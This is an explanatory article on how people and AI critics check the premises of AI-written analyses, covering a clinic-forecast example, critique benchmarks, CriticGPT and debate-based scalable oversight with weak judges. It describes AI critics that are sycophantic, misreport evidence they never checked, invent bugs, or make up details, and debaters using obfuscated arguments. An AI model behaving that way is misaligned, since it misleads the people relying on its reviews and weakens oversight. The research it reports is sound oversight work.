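# Evidence-Based Critique of the Assumptions in AI-Generated Analyses

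## What it means to question an analysis with evidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write forecasts, investment reports and literature reviews that people use to make decisions. In evidence-based critique, a critic checks such work by looking for the assumptions it depends on, comparing them with evidence, and writing objections that others can verify. The critic can be a person, another AI system, or the model that wrote the analysis, called the generator.

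### Correct reasoning from a false premise

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, and sound when the premises are true as well. This argument, adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, is valid but not sound: every toaster is solid gold, and every gold object can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. The premises of a forecast or report usually make its conclusion likely rather than certain, but the conclusion can still be wrong because a premise is false.

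Take an invented example. A physiotherapy clinic asks an AI system whether its eight clinicians can cope with next year's demand. The system answers that they can, and reasons as follows:

1. Patients booked 1,000 appointments a month last year.
2. Bookings will grow by 10%, to 1,100 a month.
3. Patients keep 80% of their appointments, according to the clinic's annual report, so the clinic should expect 880 visits a month.
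4. Each clinician can see 115 patients a month, so eight can see 920.
5. The clinic does not need to hire.

The arithmetic is right and the annual report does give 80%. But the forecast also depends on attendance staying at 80% next year, and it gives no evidence for that. If attendance rises to 90%, the clinic will have 990 visits a month and too few clinicians.

This is a false premise, which differs from three other faults the forecast might have had. A faulty step would be to multiply 1,100 by 80% and get 800. A missing step would be to state that eight clinicians can see 920 patients without mentioning the 115 figure. A wrong citation would be to cite the annual report for a number that is not in it.

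*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys methods for judging AI reasoning and makes similar distinctions. If earlier steps establish that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, a step concluding that he died in 1965 fails on validity. If a document supplied to the model gives 1955, the same step fails on groundedness, which means agreement with the question and the supplied material. An instruction to "add 42" fails on coherence if nothing before it explains the 42. The clinic forecast would pass all three tests. Groundedness only compares a step with the supplied documents, so a model that accurately copies a misleading figure from them is still grounded, and finding the problem takes outside evidence.

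A reader who only follows the argument will also miss wrong citations. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an experiment with AI reviewers, cited another paper for an error rate that rose from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became harder. Song later checked every citation against its source, found that the other paper contained no such figures, and removed them.

None of these faults proves a conclusion false. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems on which the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8%. The clinic might still manage with eight clinicians if bookings fall. A successful critique removes the analysis's support for its conclusion, so the conclusion then needs other support or revision.

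### Premise, critique and witness

A premise, or assumption, is a claim that an analysis relies on but does not establish, and that would change the conclusion if it were false. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses a similar definition to test AI systems that recommend books, films and other products. It counts a premise as "necessary" if its absence or falsity changes whether the system can carry out the request at all. In one example, a user wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue does not record type size. The premise that the system can tell which books qualify is therefore unsupported, which is a weaker charge than false. A critic should distinguish the two charges because they require different evidence.

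The formal definition of premise critique comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*. An input to a model is a pair *I* = (*P*, *Q*), where *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} is a finite set of premises and *Q* is a query that relies on them. *F*(*P*) is the set of flaws in those premises: inconsistencies, inaccuracies and contradictions. The input is flawed if *F*(*P*) is not empty. A valid critique is a piece of text that identifies a particular flaw *f* in *F*(*P*) and explains clearly what is wrong with it. Write *S*(*I*) for the set of all valid critiques of the input, and *O* for the model's output. The model exhibits premise critique ability if

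Components(*O*) ∩ *S*(*I*) ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one passage of the output is a valid critique.

Li and colleagues give the example of a library of 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. One response gives the number of Spanish books as 20 without mentioning the contradiction. Another points out the contradiction, says that it will use the later figure, and answers 15. Only the second response contains a valid critique. Most of the fifteen models they tested produced valid critiques far more often when told to look for errors.

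The library problem is easier than the clinic's in one respect, because the text contradicts itself and a careful reader can see this without outside evidence. In the clinic's case, the generator supplied a premise without stating it, and nothing else in the text conflicts with it, so a critic who names the premise without outside evidence has only raised a suspicion.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which lets a verifier evaluate the claim by looking at a small part of the work. They tested the idea in mathematics, where a witness might be a counterexample to a lemma. The claim can be that the answer contains an error, that the question is ill-posed, or that the answer leaves out too much to be checked with reasonable effort. A critique is valid when the verifier upholds it. If no critic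 produces a witness that holds up, the answer has survived scrutiny by those critics but may still be wrong.

Outside mathematics, evidence against a claim is usually weaker than a counterexample. A claim about next year's attendance, for example, can't have a counterexample yet. A source passage or a run of data can make the claim improbable, and the verifier then has to judge how improbable.

### From a list of claims to a revised analysis

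Questioning an analysis begins with listing its claims. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI pipeline that re-runs published cancer studies, all by human researchers. The pipeline splits each finding into "atomic claims" with one target each, so a sentence giving the mean, median and range of patients' ages becomes three claims. Line 3 of the clinic forecast splits the same way, into a claim about past attendance and a claim about future visits.

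Next the critic works out what each claim needs in order to be true. The hard part is finding the unwritten premises. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book on a planning method with military origins, Dewar gives the example of someone who plans a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant without asking whether the guest eats seafood. Dewar recommends writing down every important assumption and showing the list to a fresh observer, who may notice what is missing. AI systems also create hidden premises. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a study of models that turn ordinary questions into database queries, describes one way this happens, called "silent assumption injection". The model fills in a missing premise without comment, which makes a defective question look answerable.

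The third step is to choose which assumptions to check, since any analysis has more than a critic can investigate. Dewar looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning events could plausibly overturn them. In the clinic forecast, a little arithmetic is enough to identify the load-bearing assumptions. The conclusion holds until visits pass 920 a month, which would take growth in bookings of more than 15%, attendance above about 84%, or clinicians who see fewer than 110 patients each. If growth has stayed between 8% and 12% for years and clinicians' workloads have hardly changed, attendance is the assumption to check. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, likewise requires the grader to extract the three to eight assumptions that matter most to the financial model. A report that never recalculates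 its result under other values for them cannot score above "Fair".

The critic then retrieves evidence for and against the chosen premise. The annual report's figure of 80% supports it. The clinic's appointment log counts against it, because attendance averages 75% from January to August and 90% from September, when the clinic began texting reminders to patients. The twelve-month average is 80%, so the report is accurate but a poor guide to next year. An independent source would be better still, meaning one that the generator did not use and whose errors would not depend on errors in the sources it did use. If the annual report took its figure from the log, a receptionist's mistake would make both wrong, whereas billing records from another system could expose the mistake.

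Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, automates these middle steps. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewing component that can search the web. It breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, evaluates each one separately, and considers whether a wrong one is fundamental to the hypothesis. The team built the system on Gemini 2.0, which is well behind the leading models of December 2026.

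The critic can now state the objection along with the evidence for it. For the clinic, it might read: "The forecast assumes that attendance stays at 80%. According to the appointment log, attendance has been 90% every month since reminders began in September. At that rate, the clinic would have 990 visits a month and room for 920." A manager could check this in minutes, whereas an objection like "Attendance may vary" contains nothing specific to check.

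An objection can also be correct but hardly matter. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), raters scored critiques separately for correctness and for centrality, which is how much the attacked point matters to the position. All four raters gave one critique of an argument for approval voting at least 0.96 out of 1 for correctness, but no more than 0.50 for centrality and 0.35 overall. An objection that the clinic's bookings grew by 9.7% rather than 10% would also be correct but hardly matter.

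The next step is adjudication, for which Marro and colleagues allow three verdicts: upheld, rejected and unresolved. In their protocol, a panel of AI judges decides if it is unanimous, and people decide otherwise. Suppose the generator replies that attendance at the clinic always rises in autumn. The manager opens the previous year's log, finds that attendance was 75% that autumn as well, and upholds the objection. Without that log, the manager might have to leave the objection unresolved.

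Liu and colleagues' results show why this step matters. Their pipeline swaps one analytical choice in a study for a defensible alternative, reruns the analysis, and labels the finding as directly changed, qualified, stable or inconclusive. It flagged major effects in 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and concluded that nine did not establish a consequential change under a defensible alternative, while the tenth needed more review. A computer can establish that a different assumption changes the answer, but deciding whether that assumption is reasonable takes judgement, and most of the ten objections failed on that point.

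The last step is revision. The generator replaces 80% with 90% and recommends a ninth clinician. It might add that even at 85% the clinic would have 935 visits, still more than eight clinicians can see. The new forecast has a new premise, that the effect of the reminders will last, and a careful critic would test that too.

### Kinds of critic

Critics differ in what they have in front of them. Song compared the first four arrangements in this table, using a single model throughout.

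| Critic | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation in which the model wrote the analysis |
| Same session, second pass | That conversation and the first review |
| New session with the request | The original instructions and the finished analysis |
| Fresh session | The finished analysis only |
| Second model (cross-model review) | Usually the finished analysis only |
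| Critic with search or tools | The analysis and whatever the critic can look up or compute |

The argument for a fresh session is that the reasoning in the earlier conversation inclines the model to approve what it wrote. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) calls this separation context independence. A fresh session removes the conversation history but doesn't change what the model knows. A second model brings different training and perhaps different blind spots. Search and tools bring in new facts and can be combined with any of the other arrangements. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, notes that robust systems often layer several kinds of check, including human oversight.

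For the clinic, access to the log matters more than the choice of model. Any critic in the first five rows might question whether attendance is stable, but none could produce the evidence unless somebody had pasted the log into the conversation.

### Counting good and bad objections

Suppose a longer version of the forecast contains five real flaws and a critic raises six objections. Three of the objections are valid, each naming a different flaw and explaining it correctly. Recall is the share of real flaws the critic finds, here three out of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of objections that are valid, here three out of six, or 50%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which here is about 55%.

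Two of the failed objections are false alarms because they attack correct statements. The third identifies a real flaw but explains it wrongly. Cooper and colleagues give an example of this third kind. Three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality, but it blamed the wrong premise and scored 0.05 or less overall.

Uptake is whether the generator changes its analysis in response to a critique. If it acts on two of the three valid objections and one of the false alarms, the first two changes improve the forecast and the third makes it worse, so a high rate of uptake is not necessarily good.

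A critic that objected to every sentence would have excellent recall but be useless. Actual critics can score low on both recall and precision. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, documents and scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, and had the same model review them. In fresh sessions, it raised an average of 4.5 points per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error, for a precision of 31.5% and a recall of 27.1%. The scoring counted every unmatched point as a mistake, so finding a genuine error that Song had not planted lowered the reviewer's precision. Measuring recall is a more serious problem because it requires a complete list of the real flaws. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary analysis, so experts can judge only the objections the critic raised.

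A critique is sycophantic when the critic softens, drops or reverses it without new evidence to suit an author, a user or another agent. For example, the critic might drop its objection about attendance after the clinic's manager mentions a tight budget. A critique is unfaithful when it misreports the work, the evidence or the critic's reasons for its verdict, such as by citing an appointment log that the critic never opened.

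## Why finding a flaw may be easier than giving the right answer

Checking an expert's work may not always take an expert. If it did, an AI critic would be of little use unless it was as capable as the generator, and people could not check systems that knew more than they did. The best reason to think it doesn't is that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that a fifth power can never be the sum of four smaller fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can check.

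Finding it was much harder, and took a computer search and nearly two hundred years. The case for critique therefore rests on two claims. The first, that a judge can check an objection without being able to answer the question, is plainly true in many fields. The second, that a critic can find the objection without being able to answer the question, is bolder and needs to be tested by experiment.

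### What a judge needs in order to check an objection

Marro and colleagues, who define a critique as a claim with a witness, also describe the fields where such critiques work. They call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers come with an object *w* that proves the error and that a verifier can check by reading a small part of the answer. Write *q* for the question, *a* for the answer and *B* for the time or effort that the verifier can spend. In this notation, a critique with witness *w* is valid if

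Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) = upheld.

This kind of validity guarantees a real flaw only if the verifier never accepts a bad witness, which Marro and colleagues have to assume.

One example concerns an answer about operators on a Hilbert space, a topic in advanced mathematics. The answer used the name "trace norm" for the square root of a sum of squared eigenvalues. The critic objected that this formula defines the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. A judge can check this by looking up two definitions, without following the rest of the answer. The model that wrote the answer conceded the point, but one of the AI judges, GPT-3.5, still ruled in favour of the answer while explaining that the objection was valid.

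Some theoretical work supports the hope that a weak judge is enough. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates between two AI systems that let a verifier with limited computing time settle disputes about problems it could not solve itself. The honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. These debates remain vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which persuade the judge but are too hard for it to evaluate. The same researchers have since proposed another form of debate to reduce this risk.

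### A poor mathematician with a 95.3% score as a critic

Marro and colleagues tested their approach on eight models, all older than the leading ones of December 2026. In each of 44 areas of mathematics, each model wrote a question and an answer to it, and the other seven models tried to answer the question. A question counted only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the others. That model then accepted or criticised each of the other models' answers. This produced about 620 claims of error, of which panels of AI judges unanimously upheld 566 and rejected 10. The remaining 44 went to people with graduate degrees in mathematics or computer science.

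To compare answering with critiquing, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, in place of an answer key. GPT-5.4 marked 15.7% of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the eight, as right, but agreed with 95.3% of that model's critiques. This agreement rate is different from the share of critiques that judges upheld. Across the eight models, the share of answers marked right ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. The team concludes that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

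Oddly, these figures make GPT-3.5 a slightly better critic than the far more capable GPT-5.2 (94.4%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (94.6%). Either critical skill hardly varies between models, or the rate measures something other than critical skill.

Using GPT-5.4 as the answer key is probably not the main problem. An invalid objection that also fooled GPT-5.4 would count as correct, but strong models rarely disagree on questions at this level. When two of the four strongest models gave answers that survived criticism, GPT-5.4 judged them incompatible in at most 0.4% of cases.

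Marro and colleagues report an F1 score beside each agreement rate. If precision is *p* and recall is 100%, F1 equals 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Using GPT-3.5's agreement rate of 0.953 as *p* gives 0.976, exactly its reported F1 score, and the formula fits the other seven models to within about 0.001. The simplest explanation is that the calculation covers only the objections that a model made. If so, 95.3% is a precision, and errors that GPT-3.5 overlooked do not lower it, so a critic that objected only to glaring mistakes could score just as well.

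Precision also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. A critic that objected to every answer would have a precision equal to the share of wrong answers. The other seven models got 28% of their answers wrong on average, so this critic would score 28% on an even mix of their answers, and reaching 95.3% would take real skill. On answers from Phi-4 alone, the weakest of the seven, it would score almost 70%. Marro and colleagues do not report the mix of answers behind each rate, and it probably differed between models. GPT-3.5, for example, wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas. A high share of wrong answers could therefore explain much of the 95.3%, but it could explain all of it only if nearly every answer that GPT-3.5 criticised was wrong.

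The experiment gives some idea of how much the critics missed. When two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found such contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%, and in 14% to 18% of the pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5. Two answers can also share a mistake, so the critics may have missed more. The results are good evidence that a model's objections to mathematical answers are usually right, but much weaker evidence that a weak model finds most of the flaws.

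### Why premises are harder to refute

A single counterexample refutes only a claim that something always holds. Individual missed appointments don't refute the claim that patients usually keep their appointments. A claim that something exists is easier to prove than to refute, because one example proves it, while refuting it requires searching everywhere. Marro and colleagues list existential claims without a constructive proof among the cases their method does not fit. Many premises in forecasts and reports are claims about what usually happens or what exists.

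An omitted assumption causes a different problem, because there is no excerpt for the judge to read. The clinic forecast never mentions text reminders, so a critic cannot find them by reading it closely. Marro and colleagues allow a critic to object that an answer leaves out something a verifier needs. But every analysis leaves out far more than it includes, so the judge has to decide whether this omission matters, which may require understanding the whole analysis.

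Even the eventual outcome may not show whether a forecast was reasonable. If attendance turns out to be 90%, someone who gave 80% as the most likely figure was not necessarily unreasonable. Breaking the forecast into smaller questions does not always help either. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Evaluating the plan raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

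Value judgements have no counterexamples. The clinic forecast assumes that the clinic should have room for every expected visit, but a manager might prefer to save a salary by letting some patients wait a week. A critic can point out this value judgement but can't show that it is false. Saunders and colleagues suggest that on subjective tasks, where evaluators want different things, every answer may be open to criticism.

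Finally, some claims cannot be checked against any source. The clinic forecast might also assume that no competitor will open nearby next year. If a rival plans to open there but has told nobody, no search will uncover the plan. A critic who finds no evidence has shown only that the assumption is unsupported.

In all these cases the critic can still show, often with a little arithmetic, that the conclusion depends on the premise, but checking whether the premise is true becomes hard.

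### Tests with human evaluators

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether AI critiques help people judge written work. They trained GPT-3-style language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. One passage is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last line names him as "Minecraft Steve". A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

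Evaluators listed flaws in summaries, either alone or with the help of eight model-written critiques. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Because they might have been accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the unaided objections valid and 71% of the aided ones, so recall rose with almost no loss of precision.

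These models are far behind those of December 2026, and the task was easy, taking people about ten minutes at most. The more lasting part of the work compares three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer is flawed) and critiquing (stating what the flaw is). To put them on one scale, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers and measured how much better the selected answer was than an average one. For discrimination, they selected the answer using the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether it was flawed. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious and valid the critiques were, and the answer with the milder critique was selected.

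Both selection methods improved on the average answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, discrimination worked better than critiquing, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. They also mention that part of the gap may arise because a model could recognise a careless writer's style without identifying any particular flaw.

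They ran the same comparison on four artificial tasks, where a program judged the critiques. Critiquing did better than discrimination on addition and reading comprehension, but worse on a logic puzzle in which the answer must satisfy a list of conditions and a critique must name one that the answer breaks. Such a critique is about as easy to check as a critique can be, yet the models were still better at detecting that an answer was wrong than at identifying a condition it broke.

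In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code that ChatGPT had written for ordinary requests. They trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, using people's ratings of its critiques. For most of the training data, contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described them, so raters knew of at least one flaw a good critique should mention. In one example, a program must open only files inside a directory called "/safedir", and it checks that the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. For example, a path beginning "/safedir2" would pass even though it is outside "/safedir".

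When raters compared critiques of code with naturally occurring errors, without knowing who had written them, they preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases. The human critics were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python who spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The 63% measures preference rather than accuracy, since raters were also judging style and general usefulness, although they had a description of a known bug to compare against.

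The models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but still at a high rate. Longer critiques caught more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones, so the team could raise recall only by giving up precision. Combining people with the model eased this trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's with fewer invented bugs.

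A further experiment gives a rough idea of how often the objections mattered. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it objected, a person reviewed the answer alongside the objection, and in 24% of cases substantially lowered the rating because of it. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was therefore good at directing attention to bad answers, though about three-quarters of its objections did not reveal a serious problem. The main tests also used short code, and bugs that people plant differ from those that models produce.

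### Adding a reply: debate

In a debate, the generator can answer the critic, and a judge hears both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two teams tested the idea in 2024 with judges weaker than the debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read and could cite in verified quotations. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also tested tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, such as mathematics and coding, and found small gains or none. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026),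 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the benefit in the story experiments came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking. If so, new evidence from a critic can help a judge in cases where argument alone would not.

Elasky and colleagues then studied the harder case, in which the judge already has all the information. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two argue for two rounds, speaking at the same time, and neither can change sides. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. The main comparison is with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution alone.

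The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for their "correct" verdicts and the F1 for their "incorrect" verdicts, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. All the models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the shares of right and wrong verdicts that Elasky and colleagues give for the critics.

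| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Wrong solutions that the critic rejected | Critic's rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 49% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 47% | 83% |
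| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 63% | 67% |

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The Gemini judge, for example, wrongly approved 18.3% of all solutions after consultancy and 8.3% after debate, while its wrongful rejections hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues tested a second consultant only on the programming tasks, where it did not have this effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the critic's contribution.

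The paper hypothesises that two conditions explain the split between the pairs. The critic has to be better at telling right from wrong solutions than a judge that sees only the solution, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the other two. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done some of its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's statement. Because there were only five pairs and the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

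The size of the gain also depended on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pair with the stronger debater model, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The new judge scored 0.80 from the solution alone, compared with 0.66 for the old one, but both scored about 0.85 after seeing the critic's opening statement. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points, again mostly because this raised its score without a critic. Much of the critic's benefit came from supplying skill that the original judge lacked or that its instructions had suppressed.

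Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. A single written critique is therefore nearly as good as a full debate for this purpose, and it takes less computation.

### How the judges and critics went wrong

To study the errors, Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read the transcripts and sort the reasoning into categories. Nobody checked its sorting by hand, so these percentages are less certain than the scores.

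On the puzzles, between 89% and 100% of the wrong approvals came from judges who adopted the proposer's rule and checked the solution against it. In one case, the proposer described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge found that the rows matched this description and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. The description was a false premise, contradicted by one of the puzzle's own examples, but the judge never looked at that example.

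In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the solution contained a duplicate of the input, then dropped the objection. The judge tested it anyway against all five examples and rejected the solution. An objection can be useful even if the critic drops it, as long as the judge can tell from it what to check.

Critics tended to make the same mistake as the judges. They wrongly endorsed between 7% and 20% of all solutions, and in at least 85% of the endorsements that Claude Opus reviewed, they too had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. This is discouraging for premise critique because the critics' task was to challenge the solution, and they needed to question that framing to do so.

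Invented objections were less common. Critics rejected a correct solution in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming tasks. Elasky and colleagues think the rate is higher in programming because a false objection can more easily pass for a true one. A made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples, whereas a made-up account of what a program does looks convincing to a judge that can't run it. One critic worked through a correct program by hand, skipped the line that reduces a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same account. On a puzzle, another critic misread a 6 as a 7, called it an illegal colour, and kept to this objection after the proposer quoted the row. Running the program would have settled the first dispute, and looking at the row would have settled the second.

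Judges also made up details. One program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and the critic identified that case. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

### What an answer key can't measure

In that last case, the critic also wrongly said that the program printed 0. It still earned full credit because the scoring compares only the verdict with the key. The 83% in the table for gpt-oss is therefore the share of its rejections where the solution was actually wrong. The share that also explained the flaw correctly may be lower.

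An answer key also doesn't reveal that a critic wrongly accepted a premise if the final answer is right. Elasky and colleagues saw this in pilot debates on mathematics. One solution depended on the claim that a certain ratio is greatest when a sequence falls in a straight line. The critic accepted the claim without proof and checked only the arithmetic. Because the answer was right, grading against the key would have rewarded both models. In another debate, the proposer misread the conditions of a problem about sharing candy among 25 students and calculated an answer of 300. The critic confirmed the calculation and approved the wrong answer. Partly because of such cases, the researchers excluded mathematics from their main results.

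The answer key itself may be faulty. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges much worse, with wrong approvals rising from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the tasks and their tests. An AI-based review found problems in 646 of the tasks, most often a specification that a reasonable person could read in two ways. Most open-ended analyses begin with a similarly ambiguous question, such as whether the clinic can "cope", which depends on how long its patients are willing to wait.

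The judge in the main experiments also had all the information needed to reach the right verdict, so the experiments measured reasoning about information already provided. A judge who checked the clinic forecast as carefully as the best judges in those experiments, but without the appointment log, would still have approved it.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but they did not test this. Before anyone relies on debate, they recommend testing whether the critic beats the judge on a small sample of work with known verdicts. This is practical for code, but the verdict on a five-year market forecast would not be known for five years, and even a correct forecast might have rested on a false premise.

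## Tests with planted false premises

To count how often a model overlooks false premises, researchers have to know which premises are false, and the surest way to know is to plant them. They change one premise in a sound question, document or piece of reasoning and record the change. Then they give the altered version to a model and check whether its response points out the flaw.

Most of these tests put a false premise in a user's request and measure whether the model questions it before building on it. A generator that doesn't question the premise will base its analysis on the user's mistake, and a critic with the same habit will approve that analysis. Few of the tests give a model finished reasoning to review, which is a critic's usual job.

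### How researchers build and score the tests

PCBench, the benchmark that includes the problem about the library's 50 books, uses mathematics. Li and colleagues took problems at three levels of difficulty, from school arithmetic to olympiads, and planted four kinds of flaw:

- A contradictory premise conflicts directly with another statement, as in the library problem.
- A contradictory inference conflicts with what several statements imply together. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, but the text also says that she uses 182 yards, which is half.
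- A flawed partial solution accompanies a sound problem, and the model has to complete it.
- A distracting question follows a sound problem and a faulty solution. It concerns the same topic but not the mistake.

The team prepared 100 problems for each flaw at each level, 1,200 in all. Each has three versions: the sound original, the flawed problem, and the flawed problem with an instruction to check the premises for errors. A model that reports a flaw only when told to check can find it, but without the instruction it either doesn't check or doesn't report what it finds.

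RPCBench, the test of systems that recommend products, is larger and closer to everyday use. Each of its 4,623 cases contains a user's history, a catalogue and a request about films, news, local businesses, sports goods or books. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write the requests in pairs, one sound and one with a planted flaw, in wording as similar as possible. Each model reviewed the other's work, and people then removed duplicates. The supplied material is enough to expose every flaw, so the test does not require searching for outside evidence.

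Three AI judges score each response on four variables. Detection, *D*, is 1 if the response says that something is wrong with the request and 0 if it doesn't. Localisation, *L*, is 2 if the response identifies the root cause, 1 if the diagnosis is incomplete and 0 if it is wrong. Handling, *S*, also runs from 0 to 2 and rates what the response does next, such as asking a question or refusing. Evidence faithfulness, *F*, is 2 if the response sticks to the supplied material, 1 if it distorts that material and 0 if it relies on anything else. For *N* responses, the main measures are:

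- detection rate = Σ*D* / *N*
- localisation accuracy = Σ(*D* × *L*) / (2 × Σ*D*)
- evidence faithfulness = Σ*F* / (2 × *N*)

Suppose a model detects five of ten flaws, and diagnoses four of them fully and the fifth partly. Its detection rate is 50%, but its localisation accuracy is (4 × 2 + 1) / (2 × 5), or 0.9, because the calculation excludes the five flaws it missed. Chen and colleagues also calculate a composite score, which multiplies the detection rate by the harmonic mean of localisation and handling, so missed flaws lower the score.

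Two graduate students scored 500 of the responses to check the judges. They agreed with the judges on detection in 95.2% of cases and on localisation in 88.2%, but on faithfulness in only 75.6%. Faithfulness is also an awkward measure for evidence-based critique, because a response scores 0 if it brings in outside information, even if true.

### What models notice without being asked

On PCBench, the fifteen models pointed out an average of 26% of the flaws without being told to check for them, and 66% when told to. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 4.0% to 74.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had the best result without that instruction, at 40.5%. The models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind those of December 2026, so the figures are out of date, but the gap shows how much the instruction mattered.

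Direct contradictions were the easiest flaws to detect, and DeepSeek-V3 caught more than 55% of them unprompted. Contradictions that a reader has to infer were harder. Every model did badly on the flawed partial solutions. These most resemble an AI-written analysis, because the mistake is in reasoning that the model has to continue. Scores were also low on the distracting questions, though failing to point out the mistake is more excusable there, because a model can ignore it and still answer the new question correctly. Detection fell as the mathematics got harder. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest, where it was still the best of the leading models.

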